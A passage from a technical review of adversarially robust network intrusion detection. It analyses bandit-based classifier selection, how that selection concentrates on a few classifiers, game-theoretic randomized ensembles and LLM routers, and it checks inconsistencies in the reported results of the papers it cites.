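The accuracies would make sense if about half of the test flows were benign. Apollon's 75.5% under HopSkipJump would then be the average of the 52.6% of malicious flows it caught and the 98.4% of benign flows it let through. The F1 scores do not fit this explanation, because those two rates would give Apollon an F1 of about 0.68 and the table lists 0.56. Averaging F1 over several rounds could account for part of the gap, but the paper does not mention such averaging for the attacks. In the ZOO results, each single classifier's AUC is also exactly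 0.01 higher than its accuracy, which is hard to explain for five such different models.

The discrepancies are far smaller than the differences in performance between Apollon and its members, so they do not overturn the finding that Apollon did better under these attacks. But the exact figures are not reliable to the four decimal places reported.

### Follow-up work on Apollon

In a student thesis, *Weiterentwicklung und Evaluation eines adversarial robusten Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, L. T. (2025) added classifiers to Apollon's pool and tried other selection rules, again on CIC-IDS-2017. The larger pool markedly improved both accuracy and resistance to black-box attacks, while the new selection rules brought only occasional gains. The choice of classifiers therefore seems to have mattered more than the method of selecting among them.

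The thesis summary lists Thompson sampling among the rules that replaced Apollon's original selector, but Paya and colleagues describe that selector as Thompson sampling. The summary may be loosely worded, or the published code may not use Thompson sampling, which might also explain the ties and the steady selection shares.

No independent team appears to have published a rerun of Apollon's attack tests. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in AI-Powered Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) repeats Apollon's original results on CIC-IDS-2017, which were 93.04% accuracy under ZOO and 75.50% under HopSkipJump. It compares them with its own system's 99.96% and 99.92% on CSE-CIC-IDS-2018. The paper notes that the comparisons are "relative across datasets", so the table cannot establish which defence is stronger.

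The same study comes close to the comparison with voting that Apollon's evaluation lacks. Nguyen and colleagues started with an existing detector, APELID, which takes a weighted average of four tree-based ensembles and a neural network. HopSkipJump cut the accuracy of each tree-based member to between 1% and 14%, but the combined system was still 52.75% accurate. That looks much like Apollon's result, even though APELID uses no bandit or random selection.

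The attack was unrealistic. Nguyen and colleagues built separate examples against each member, let each member label its own version of the input, and then combined the answers. A real attacker sends one flow, which every member sees. The attack tool also never searched for a flow that would beat the average as a whole. The 52.75% is therefore a poor measure of how well a vote would hold up, and it cannot be used to judge whether Apollon's random selection is any better than voting.

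### IDS-Anta and its successor

*IDS-Anta*, by Kousik Barik and Sanjay Misra, appeared in the journal Software Impacts. The package contains Thompson sampling, tools for generating attacks, and ant colony optimisation, a search method modelled on how ants reinforce good paths with scent. Barik and Misra validated it on three public datasets and say it can identify adversarial attacks without weakening ordinary detection.

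*SHIELD-IDS* describes the pipeline more fully. IDS-Anta puts all features on a common scale, reduces them to fewer dimensions, and then uses Thompson sampling to choose among a random forest, a support vector machine (which separates classes by the widest possible margin), logistic regression and a deep neural network. The paper attributes IDS-Anta to different authors and a different journal, which is a minor reason to doubt its other details.

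Its results for IDS-Anta on ordinary traffic cannot all be correct. On CIC-IDS-2017, the system has an accuracy of 99.58% but a precision, recall (detection rate) and F1 of exactly 1. With no false alarms and no missed attacks, its accuracy should be 100%. The results on the other two collections have the same inconsistency. *SHIELD-IDS* also lists an F1 of 0.77 for logistic regression on CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.97, although F1 always lies between precision and recall.

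#### A vote in place of the bandit

The new system in *SHIELD-IDS*, called IDS-Anta++, adds XGBoost and LightGBM to the pool and processes each input in three stages:

1. An isolation forest cuts the data at random and measures how few cuts it takes to separate the input from everything else. If the input comes apart too easily, the system labels it malicious at once.
2. A median filter replaces each feature with the median of itself and its two neighbours in the list of features.
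3. All six classifiers vote.

The filter comes from image processing, where neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other. Neighbouring columns in a table of traffic features may be unrelated, so the filter may overwrite useful information along with the attacker's changes. The six voters can also split evenly, and if the program counts a tie as benign, an attacker needs to fool only three of them, not the four that *SHIELD-IDS* claims.

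IDS-Anta++ still keeps the records that Thompson sampling uses, but it assigns labels by vote. Its attack results therefore provide evidence about filtering and voting but not about bandit selection. The table of attack results has no row for IDS-Anta, so it cannot support the abstract's claim of "measurable robustness gains" over that system.

#### Checking the attack table

*SHIELD-IDS* used the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.1, to attack the neural network and ZOO to attack the random forest. On CIC-IDS-2017, accuracy under attack was 72.0% for the undefended neural network and 84.5% for IDS-Anta++. This is a gain of 12.5 percentage points, or 17.4% of the undefended network's accuracy, although the paper reports it as 17.4 percentage points.

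The undefended support vector machine did better than either, at 86.5%, but this means little because its other scores match those of a program that ignores its input and always names the more common class. If that class makes up a share q of the test set, the program's accuracy is q. If precision and F1 are averaged over both classes, weighted by class size, its precision is q² and its F1 is 2q² / (1 + q). With q = 0.865, these come to 0.7482 and 0.8024, exactly the scores of the support vector machine.

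The same method works for all the other rows. Every accuracy, precision and F1 in the table fits a test set of 200 inputs, 173 from the larger class and 27 from the smaller, though a multiple of 200 in the same proportions would fit equally well. The counts below assume 200 inputs.

| System | Accuracy | Larger class right (of 173) | Smaller class right (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, undefended | 72.0% | 133 | 11 |
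| Random forest, undefended | 79.5% | 153 | 6 |
| Random forest with smoothing | 82.0% | 162 | 2 |
| Vote | 83.0% | 165 | 1 |
| IDS-Anta++ | 84.5% | 169 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, undefended | 86.0% | 172 | 0 |
| Support vector machine, undefended | 86.5% | 173 | 0 |

Systems lower in the table have higher accuracy and come closer to giving every input the same label. IDS-Anta++ misclassifies every input in the smaller class, and its accuracy is two points below that of a program that always predicts the larger class.

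*SHIELD-IDS* does not state which class was larger. In CIC-IDS-2017 as a whole, 83% of flows are benign, so the 27 inputs were probably malicious. If so, IDS-Anta++ missed every attack in the test, while the undefended neural network caught 11. If the 27 were benign, IDS-Anta++ raised a false alarm on every legitimate flow.

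## Why does selection concentrate on one or two strong classifiers?

A bandit algorithm that works well sends nearly all inputs to its best arm. In the earlier example with three classifiers, B (right 85% of the time) had about a 15% chance of beating A (right 90% of the time). With ten times as many results, that chance fell to about 0.03%.

The effective number of classifiers puts a figure on this concentration. If sᵢ is the selection share of classifier i, meaning the fraction of inputs it judges, the effective number is

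1 / Σᵢ sᵢ².

The effective number of classifiers is 5 when five classifiers have equal shares and 1 when a single classifier has the whole share. Shares of 85% and 15% give 1.34. With the longer records the effective number is 1.001, so an attacker who prepares only for A will almost never face another classifier.

### How often a good algorithm picks a weaker classifier

In practice B's record would grow more slowly than A's, because Thompson sampling updates only the arm it picks. B's draws therefore stay widely scattered and occasionally beat A's, so B's share of the picks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

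Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how fast it can shrink. Over a large number of inputs T, an efficient algorithm picks an arm with success rate p about

ln T / KL(p, p*)

times, where p* is the success rate of the best arm. In the long run, no algorithm can manage with fewer picks if it is to do well whatever the success rates turn out to be. "Doing well" here means that regret grows more slowly than any power of T. A rule that always picks A fails this test, because it has low regret only when A happens to be the best arm.

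KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence an average result from the weaker arm gives that its success rate is p and not p*. For rewards of 0 and 1 it is

KL(p, p*) = p · ln(p / p*) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − p*)).

For B and A, KL(0.85, 0.90) is 0.0122, so B would judge about 1,130 of a million inputs.

The logarithm arises because an algorithm that wrongly rejects B can lose reward on nearly all T inputs, so it should keep testing B until the chance of a mistake is about 1 in T. After n results from B, the odds against B being as good as A have grown by a factor of roughly e^(n · KL), so reaching that threshold takes ln T / KL results. Lai and Robbins proved the limit by comparing a case where B is worse than A with one where B is slightly better. An algorithm that tests B too rarely in the first case cannot distinguish it from the second, so it will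 also choose B too rarely when B is the better classifier.

In *Thompson Sampling*, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) gave the first proof that Thompson sampling reaches this limit. Their proof covers rewards of 0 and 1. Agrawal and Goyal's earlier bound allowed many more picks of the weaker arms.

### The five classifiers after a million inputs

The table applies the formula to the accuracies that Paya and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic from CIC-IDS-2017, with T = 1,000,000 (ln T ≈ 13.8).

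| Classifier | Accuracy | KL from the forest | Expected picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.96% | – | about 991,200 |
| Decision tree | 99.80% | 0.00162 | about 8,500 |
| Neural network | 97.66% | 0.0725 | about 190 |
| Logistic regression | 95.16% | 0.185 | about 75 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.94% | 1.95 | about 7 |

The forest would classify about 99% of the inputs, and the effective number of classifiers would be about 1.02. Measured by regret, this is an excellent result. Picking the four weaker classifiers would add about 24 wrong labels in a million inputs, compared with about 80,600 if the selector used all five equally often. A bandit algorithm can keep its regret low only by rarely picking the weaker classifiers.

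The formula is asymptotic, so it is accurate only when T is very large. For 10,000 inputs, it gives the tree about 5,700 picks, more than half, although the tree is weaker than the forest. But 10,000 inputs are too few to tell the two apart. In 1,000 flows, the forest makes 0.4 errors on average and the tree makes 2, so the tree would do at least as well by luck in about a quarter of comparisons of that length. Naive Bayes gets about 17 of its first 50 flows wrong, so the bandit drops it almost at once.

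In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) divide learning into three phases. The algorithm first picks all arms about equally often, then the differences between arms begin to show, and picks of the weaker arms grow with the logarithm of T only in the last phase. They warn that the last phase "may often be out of reach in applications". They also found that the regret of some algorithms stays well below the Lai–Robbins limit in any experiment of practical length, so the true counts could be lower than those in the table.

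The proof for Thompson sampling does not confirm the counts in the table either. The upper limit that Kaufmann and colleagues proved includes a constant that exceeds 1.5 million picks for these accuracies, which is more than the total number of inputs. The counts are best treated as estimates of scale, and the tree's count is the least certain.

### Concentration in systems that choose between language models

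Studies of bandits in intrusion detection report little about how often each classifier is selected, and Chen, for instance, gives no figures for this. Better measurements come from routers, programs that choose which large language model answers each request. Their rewards usually combine answer quality with cost or speed, but the selection problem is the same.

*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested several bandit algorithms on a pool of ten models. A version of Thompson sampling that chooses based on features of the request ended up using about two of the ten, and one model answered 72.8% of requests. If a second model answered the rest, the effective number of models was about 1.7. This router scored 70.00 on the benchmark, slightly below the 70.31 for always using the best single model.

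*RouterWorld* (2026) describes a more complete collapse onto one model. In a pool of three models, several routers that received only the chosen model's result ended up sending everything to Qwen3-235B. The paper calls this "rational given the reward structure", because the strongest model made the fewest errors and finished its tasks soonest. The pattern persisted with six models.

### What makes concentration worse

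Concentration does the most harm when the reward does not reflect robustness. In a sample log from Apollon, the program uses ordinary traffic to set each classifier's rewards right after training. Chen's system bases its rewards on a validation set that it updates from time to time, so an evasion attack can affect which classifier is picked only if altered flows enter that set with correct labels. Clean accuracy can be a poor guide to behaviour under attack. Logistic regression was more robust than the forest against HopSkipJump, but based on its clean accuracy it would be picked only about 75 times in a million.

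Rewards from live traffic help less than one might expect if the gaps in accuracy are large. Suppose that a fraction e of all flows are altered so that the forest misses every one and logistic regression catches every one. Logistic regression becomes the more accurate classifier only when

0.9516 · (1 − e) + e > 0.9996 · (1 − e),

which requires e to be above about 4.6%. An attacker could send 40,000 altered flows in every million, all of which would get past the forest, and a bandit that maximises accuracy would still be right to prefer the forest. For naive Bayes to overtake the forest in the same way, altered flows would have to make up about a quarter of the traffic.

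Near-duplicate classifiers are harder to notice, because they make the selection shares look well spread. For example, a forest and a single tree trained on the same flows are likely to have some of the same weaknesses. Suppose a selector uses two classifiers equally often, and an attacker builds examples that always fool the first. If 90% of them also fool the second, 95% get through on average. If only 10% do, 55% get through, although the effective number of classifiers is 2 in both cases.

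Selection by accuracy can favour such pairs. In the published results that Paya and colleagues collected, forests and single trees were among the most accurate classifiers for network traffic, so a bandit may well settle on two models of the same family. Two of the three arms in Chen's pool, the random forest and XGBoost, are also built from trees. Paya and colleagues note as a limitation that a lack of diversity in the pool may reduce Apollon's robustness.

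### What eases it

#### Close accuracies

If two classifiers are almost equally accurate, the bandit has little reason to prefer one. That does not mean it will use them equally. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, studied Thompson sampling with two arms that always succeed. If the algorithm has picked the first arm n₁ times and the second n₂ times, it picks the first arm next with probability

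(n₁ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2).

An arm that has had 8 of the first 10 picks therefore has a 75% chance of the next one. Early luck reinforces itself, and Kalvit and Zeevi proved that the first arm's final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one run out of five, one of the two identical arms would take at least 90% of the picks. The effective number of arms averages about 1.57, compared with 2 for an even split. Kalvit and Zeevi's simulations show similar but less extreme imbalances when the arms sometimes fail.

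Good intrusion detectors are close to this case because they are nearly always right. On CIC-DDoS-2019, the random forest and the decision tree both had an accuracy of 99.99%, yet Apollon chose the decision tree 60% of the time. If the bandit was learning during that test, chance alone could have produced that share.

The opposite happens with two arms that always fail. Each failure lowers an arm's chance of being chosen next, so each arm's share of the choices settles at one half. A new bandit facing an attack that beats every classifier would therefore spread its choices evenly.

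UCB1 also divides its picks evenly between equal arms. For two arms with a small gap Δ, Kalvit and Zeevi show that the better arm's share λ approaches the solution of

1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = Δ · √(T / (2 ln T)).

For the forest and the tree on CIC-IDS-2017, with Δ = 0.0016 and a million inputs, λ is about 0.60. UCB1 would therefore pick the tree nearly 400,000 times, whereas the formula for an efficient algorithm gives 8,500. UCB1's bonus depends only on how often it has picked each arm, so it treats the results of a classifier that almost never errs as if they were as noisy as coin tosses. Chen also found that UCB explored too much. UCB1's choices are predictable, which weakens it as a defence despite its high effective number of classifiers, about 1.9.

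In routers that predict how well each model will answer, close scores can cause selection to concentrate on one model. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes routing collapse, in which such routers choose the most expensive model too often as the budget rises. When candidates are nearly tied, small prediction errors decide the choice, and these errors increasingly favour the strongest model as more strong models become affordable.

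#### Changing traffic

The Lai–Robbins formula assumes that success rates stay fixed. If they change, old results become less informative and there is more reason to test the other classifiers again. Basic Thompson sampling does not adjust for this, because it never discards a result. After a million clean inputs, the forest would need about 1,600 consecutive misses before its mean success rate fell to the tree's. If the same attack also fooled the tree, the system would miss several thousand flows before the neural network received 1% of the traffic.

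Selection concentrates less when the bandit forgets old results, because it stays closer to the early phase of learning. If it counts only the latest 10,000 results, setting T = 10,000 in the formula gives a rough estimate that the neural network would judge about 1.3% of inputs, compared with 0.02% over a million inputs without forgetting.

#### Choosing by input

Different classifiers may be best for different inputs, so a selector that can recognise those inputs can benefit from using several classifiers. Bao and colleagues tested this by fitting a router to the results of all ten models on every benchmark question. The router used all ten models and sent about 32% of the questions to the one it chose most often. When they removed the features of the request, the router sent every question to that one model. The router scored 74.05 with the features and 70.31 without them, so in this case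 spreading the choices also improved performance.

Their Thompson sampling router used 424 features but still concentrated its choices. It received feedback only on the model it chose, and they attribute this kind of concentration to having too little feedback for the number of features.

Choosing by input can also make a security system predictable. Once learning stops, a rule that always picks the classifier with the highest predicted score gives the same input to the same classifier every time. The attacker may also be able to influence the choice. In Bao and colleagues' tests, rewording a request while keeping its meaning much the same changed the chosen model in 16.7% of cases.

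### Why Apollon's reported shares are more spread out

On CIC-IDS-2017, Apollon chose the forest and the tree together about 40% of the time and the forest alone 28% of the time, far from the 99% that the formula gives the forest. Paya and colleagues do not explain the difference. The explanation below is an inference from their description and accuracy figures.

Short records could explain some of the spread in selection. A bandit that starts each test afresh will spread its choices at first, especially between the forest and the tree, but it should soon stop choosing the three weaker classifiers.

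The early spread of choices could persist if Apollon fixed its distributions after only 50 results per classifier. Typical records would then be 50/0 for the forest and the tree, 49/1 for the neural network, 48/2 for logistic regression and 33/17 for naive Bayes. With these records, Apollon would pick the forest and the tree about 43% of the time each and the other three about 13% of the time in total. If it also rounded its draws, the forest and the tree would often tie, and the pattern would look much like the reported one. Long records would not produce this pattern. The smaller cluster in the sample log holds 274,888 flows, and with that many results per classifier, the tree would almost never beat the forest.

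The rewards might also come from the flows that Apollon used for training. Trees grown with default settings can fit their training data almost perfectly, so the forest and the tree could both earn near-perfect rewards and often tie. That would explain why Apollon chose these two so often, but not why it also chose weaker classifiers.

Separate clusters can make the overall shares look spread out even when each cluster uses only one arm. If the smaller cluster in the log sent everything to the forest–tree pair and the larger one sent everything to the forest, the overall shares would be 43% and 57%. The effective number would be almost 2, yet an attacker who knew a flow's cluster would know which arm would classify it. Learning separately in each cluster also requires extra picks, but by the formula this raises the tree's total only from about 8,500 to about 16,000 in a million.

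Combined arms inflate the count further. If the pair counts as a separate arm, Apollon's effective number on CIC-IDS-2017 was between 3.1 and 4.2, depending on how the remaining 32% of choices were divided. If every choice involving the forest counts as the forest, the figure drops to about 2.

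## When is a random mixture harder to evade than the best single classifier?

Concentration on one classifier harms a defence only if spreading the choices would have stopped more attacks. Game theory can show when it would.

In the simplest version of the game, the defender sets the selection shares and the attacker picks an attack. The attacker knows the shares but not which classifier the selector will draw. An attack's overall success rate is the average of its success rates against the classifiers, weighted by their selection shares. The game is zero-sum because the attacker wants to maximize this rate and the defender wants to minimize it.

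Suppose there are two classifiers and two attacks, with these success rates:

| | Against classifier 1 | Against classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Attack B | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Attack A succeeds 90% of the time against classifier 1 and 20% against classifier 2, while attack B succeeds 10% of the time against classifier 1 and 80% against classifier 2. If the defender picks classifier 1 with probability s and classifier 2 otherwise, A succeeds at a rate of 0.2 + 0.7s and B at 0.8 − 0.7s. The attacker uses the attack with the higher rate, so the defender does best where the rates are equal, at s = 3/7. Both attacks then succeed 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the best attack against classifier 2, the better single classifier.

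This gain disappears as attack A gets better at fooling classifier 2:

| A's success against classifier 2 | Best share for classifier 1 | Attacker's success, best mixture | Attacker's success, best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 11% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | any | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the last row, A fools both classifiers 90% of the time, so the shares make no difference. Mixing helps only if the classifiers have different weaknesses.

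This calculation does not use accuracy on ordinary traffic, but a bandit may learn only from that. If classifier 1 is slightly more accurate on clean data and a bandit therefore gives it 99% of the inputs, attack A succeeds 89.3% of the time, which is almost the worst result that any shares could produce.

### Shares for real classifiers

Sengupta and colleagues solved this kind of game for their system, MTDeep, with the three digit-reading networks described earlier and six that recognise objects in photographs. They attacked the digit networks with the fast gradient sign method and the photograph networks with universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools a particular network when added to almost any image.

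The table gives the accuracy that remains under the most damaging of these attacks, worked out from their measurements.

| Choice of network | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate network on clean images | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Single network that holds up best under attack | 11.6% | 22.2% |
| All networks equally often | 24.5% | 35.4% |
| Shares from the game | 29.2% | 41.9% |

A bandit rewarded on clean photographs would settle on ResNet-152, which classifies 95.5% of them correctly but only 16.0% under the perturbation designed against it. The game's mixture uses that network 19% of the time. Mixing substantially improves accuracy under attack, although the photograph pool's differential immunity is only 0.34, not much above the digit pool's 0.29. Most attacked images are still mislabelled, even with mixing.

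The full calculation also includes legitimate users. It weights accuracy under attack by α, the probability that an input comes from an attacker, and accuracy on clean images by 1 − α. When α is zero, MTDeep uses only the most accurate network, and it starts to mix networks as attacks become more common.

Equal shares did worse than a single network when Sengupta and colleagues retrained the digit networks on adversarial examples and added a stronger attack. They tried the stronger attack on only 20 images. The convolutional network alone was right at least 80% of the time under every attack, but equal shares would lower this minimum to 76.7%. They report an error rate of about 24% for MTDeep in this test, which contradicts their claim that MTDeep can never be less secure than any of its members. That figure is probably the error rate for equal shares. By their measurements, giving about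 60% of images to the convolutional network and 40% to a simpler one would leave an accuracy of 84%.

MTDeep's attacker can choose only attacks that each target one network or use a known general method. An attacker who designed an image to fool several networks at once might do better. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) included such attacks. Its pool contained different kinds of network as well as complete defences, such as adversarial training and random image transformations. Examples built to fool one defence fooled another only about 22% of the time on average, which suggested that mixing could help.

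Rathbun and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows every defence in the pool and all its internal parameters. They tested standard gradient attacks on single models and three new attacks. The first averages the gradient over many random transformations, so that a defence's randomness no longer hides which way to change the image. The second adds up the gradients of several defences to find one image that fools them all. The third extends this to systems that reject an image when their members disagree. They tabulated the results and computed the best shares by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

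They report that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the mixture was 37.3% more robust than any single defence they tested. The best single defence was 52% accurate under its strongest attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection, they report an increase of 45.65%. As with MTDeep, the shares are optimal only against the attacks in the table.

### Attacks tailored to each input

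A table of average success rates understates the threat from an attacker who can choose a different change for each input. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) analysed this stronger attacker in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. They define a classifier's adversarial risk as the fraction of inputs it gets wrong when the attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each one. For a mixture, they also average over the random choice of classifier.

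With two classifiers, every input falls into one of five groups. The attacker may be able to fool neither classifier, only the first, only the second, both with the same change, or either one but only with different changes. If the last four groups make up fractions a₁, a₂, b and c of the inputs, the mixture's risk is

R = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + b + c · max(s₁, s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection shares. Only the last group rewards mixing. For those inputs the attacker has to aim at one of the classifiers and will choose the one with the larger share, so equal shares are best.

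As s₁ goes from 0 to 1, the risk follows one straight line up to one half and another after it. Its lowest point must therefore be at 0, one half or 1. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that equal shares beat both classifiers exactly when

c > |R₁ − R₂|,

where R₁ and R₂ are the classifiers' own risks. The mixture's risk is then (R₁ + R₂ − c) / 2. Suppose the risks are 0.5 and 0.4. If c is 0.3, equal shares lower the risk to 0.30. If c is only 0.05, equal shares give 0.425, so the defender should use the second classifier alone. Unequal shares such as 3/7 and 4/7 were best in the earlier example only because that attacker had to use one method for everything.

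In a larger pool, if R₁ to R_M are the classifiers' risks in ascending order, no mixture can have a risk below the smallest value of R_k / k. For five classifiers that an attacker can always fool individually, this limit is one fifth. A mixture reaches it only if it chooses each classifier with equal probability and no single change to an input fools two of them.

Splitting traffic unequally raises the risk of evasion, because an attacker can target only the most used classifier. If a bandit sent 99% of Apollon's traffic to the random forest, an attacker whose flows always fooled the forest, as HopSkipJump's did, would get at least 99% of them past the selector, however robust the other four classifiers were.

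Real mixtures fall far short of the theoretical limit. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests on CIFAR-10, a small adversarially trained network classified 42.0% of attacked images correctly. They then trained four more networks, each on examples that fooled the mixture so far, and the mixture of five reached 47.4%. If all five had been as robust as the first, the limit would have allowed about 88%. They explain that because attacks transfer between classifiers, it is very hard to get a large group of inputs that need different changes to fool different classifiers.

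The mixture still saved computation. With four networks it reached 46.4%, compared with 46.3% for an ensemble that averaged the outputs of four networks on every image. The mixture ran only one network per image, so it needed a quarter of the computation.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the two-classifier result to mixtures of any size:

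risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − matching penny gap.

The average uses the selection shares as weights. The gap is named after matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to guess which side of a coin the other chose. For each input, the gap is the total selection share of the classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single change can fool. Suppose the attacker can fool any of three equally used classifiers, but at most two with the same change. The gap for that input is then 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

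If the gap is zero for all inputs, the mixture can't beat its best member. This happens when one classifier's boundary lies entirely inside another's, as with a single detector set to several alarm thresholds. Any malicious flow that gets past the strictest setting also gets past the others, so choosing a setting at random is no harder for this attacker to evade than always using the strictest one.

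### With two labels, a fixed rule can do as well

A random mixture that beats all its members may still be no better than a fixed combination of them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that when there are only two labels, such as malicious and benign, every random mixture has a corresponding weighted vote that, with a suitable threshold, has an equal or lower adversarial risk.

Suppose a defence selects one of three classifiers at random, with equal probability. It can be compared with three fixed rules, which raise an alarm if at least one, at least two or all three classifiers call the input malicious. If an attacker alters a malicious flow so that it fools two of the classifiers but not the third, random selection misses it two times out of three. The first rule catches it and the other two miss it, so the rules also miss it two times out of three on average. Random selection's error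 rate equals the rules' average error rate for every input, including benign ones. Its risk is therefore exactly the average of the three rules' risks, and at least one rule must do as well or better.

The best rule by this measure may be useless in practice. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which randomisation helps. Half of the inputs, here called benign, lie at 0 on a line. The other half, called malicious, lie at −1 or +1 with equal probability. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels everything below −½ malicious, and the other labels everything above ½ malicious. Under attack, each classifier alone gets every input wrong. Drawing one at random lowers the risk to 3/4, because a benign input can move to only one side and so can fool only one of the classifiers.

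The theorem of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues implies that a fixed rule does at least as well here. Raising an alarm only when both classifiers flag the input gives a risk of 1/2, which is lower than the mixture's. But no input can be both below −½ and above ½, so this rule achieves its lower risk by never raising an alarm. A comparison of detectors should therefore also set a minimum detection rate.

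The theorem assumes an attacker who already knows every classifier and all the shares, so it does not cover how much harder random selection makes it to learn about the system through queries. Apollon's tests mainly measured this effect. A fixed vote also has to run every classifier on every input, unlike random selection.

Randomisation can help when there are more than two labels. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) describes five equally common inputs from five different classes, arranged in a ring. The attacker can make any two neighbours look identical. A fixed classifier must get at least one of each neighbouring pair wrong, so it can protect at most two of the five inputs and its risk is at least 3/5. When two neighbours look identical, a randomised classifier can give each of their labels half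 of the time, which lowers the risk to 1/2.

With two labels, neighbours in such a ring would have to alternate between classes, so the ring would have an even number of inputs and a fixed classifier could protect every second one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed that, with more labels, randomisation can reduce the risk by almost 1/2 in some cases. They also proved that randomisation helps only if the inputs contain a ring of this general kind or one of two related patterns. Some intrusion detectors name the type of attack, but an intruder usually cares only whether the flow passes as benign.

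### When changes cost the attacker something

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a game in which the attacker is penalised for altering inputs, either for each input changed or for the size of the change. The score is the attacker's gains minus this penalty. They proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture has a better worst-case score, even with two labels. Without the penalty, they found that the attacker alters everything within reach and a single classifier can be the best response.

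The proof starts with any classifier, finds the best attack on it, and then adds a second classifier that is the best response to that attack. An attack that works well on one of the two will fail on the other, so giving the second classifier a small share of the mixture lowers the attacker's score. The result holds for an attacker who does not randomise.

The cost of evasion also explains why uncertainty helped in the two-filter example by Biggio and colleagues. The matching penny gap is zero because the change that beats the stricter filter beats both. However, that change cost more than the spammer stood to gain. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar effect for people who alter their data to get a favourable decision. In one example, the best deterministic classifier had a risk of 0.43 and a mixture had a risk of 0.34, because many people who could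 beat one member at an acceptable cost could not do the same with the other.

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture of two networks, using the first for 80% of images and the second for 20%. They reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag later broke this defence with a stronger attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). Their theorem for two classifiers also casts doubt on the 80/20 split, because an unequal split is never the only best choice against an attacker who tailors each change.

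### Can a selector learn the right shares?

A defender who doesn't know the attacks in advance has to learn the shares from experience. Good shares exist. Meunier and colleagues proved that when both sides may randomise, the game always has an approximate mixed equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain much by changing alone, and that the equilibrium is exact for a finite pool of classifiers. Their proof assumes a bounded measure of error and some technical conditions, but it lets the attacker choose as well as possible among the allowed changes. At equilibrium it doesn't matter who moves first, so the defender could publish the shares without losing anything, as long as each draw stays secret.

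Freund and Schapire, in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), showed how a learner can find these shares through repeated play. Let v be the attacker's success rate at equilibrium, which is 0.5 in the opening example. The argument has three steps:

1. Whatever attacks the attacker uses over a long run, at least one classifier would have held their average success rate to v or less.
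2. A selector with low regret does almost as well as that classifier. The attacker's average success rate is therefore at most v plus the regret per input.
3. If the attacker always chose the best attack for the current shares, no single attack would have done better over the whole run. The selector's average shares therefore hold every attack to the same limit.

As regret per input shrinks towards zero, the average shares approach the best possible ones. In the opening example, the attacker uses A whenever classifier 1 has more than 3/7 of the choices. Classifier 1 then makes many errors and its share falls. When that share drops below 3/7, the attacker switches to B and it rises again.

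Meunier and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. Each round, it finds the best attack on the current mixture, measures how each classifier does against it, and lowers the shares of those that do badly. With five classifiers and an exact way of finding the best attack, 10,000 rounds bring the mixture within 4.5 percentage points of the lowest possible risk. Finding the best attack is usually computationally hard, so they approximated it. On CIFAR-10, training mixtures this way improved on standard adversarial training by a little over one percentage point, and training two networks took about four times as long as training one.

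That algorithm only has to learn how often to use each classifier in a fixed pool. Some methods for games with a continuous range of strategies must store every strategy either side has played, which *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) describes as impractical for large datasets.

Exp3 needs no such history. For two classifiers and 10,000 attacked inputs, its regret bound is about 310, or 0.031 per input, so the attacker's average success rate in the opening example would be at most 0.531. This result requires correct feedback on the attacked inputs themselves.

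Ordinary traffic weakens the guarantee. If 10,000 attacks are spread over a million flows, the regret bound for all the traffic is about 3,100 errors, all of which could be missed attacks. Exp3 would also maximise accuracy on all traffic, which can favour a classifier that the attacks always evade.

UCB1 and Thompson sampling have no such guarantee, because their regret bounds assume fixed success rates. In the opening example, if the attacker can predict UCB1's next choice, they can use A whenever classifier 1 is next and B whenever classifier 2 is next. Classifier 1 then succeeds 10% of the time and classifier 2 succeeds 20% of the time, so UCB1 settles on classifier 2, and the attacker gets through about 80% of the time. Classifier 1 would have stopped about 90% of those attacks, since nearly all of them were B. But UCB1 gets no data on how classifier 1 performs against B, because the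 attacker switches to A whenever classifier 1 is next.

Thompson sampling draws at random, but once it has concentrated on one classifier, an attacker can predict its choices almost as well.

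## Do attacks built against one kind of classifier fool the others?

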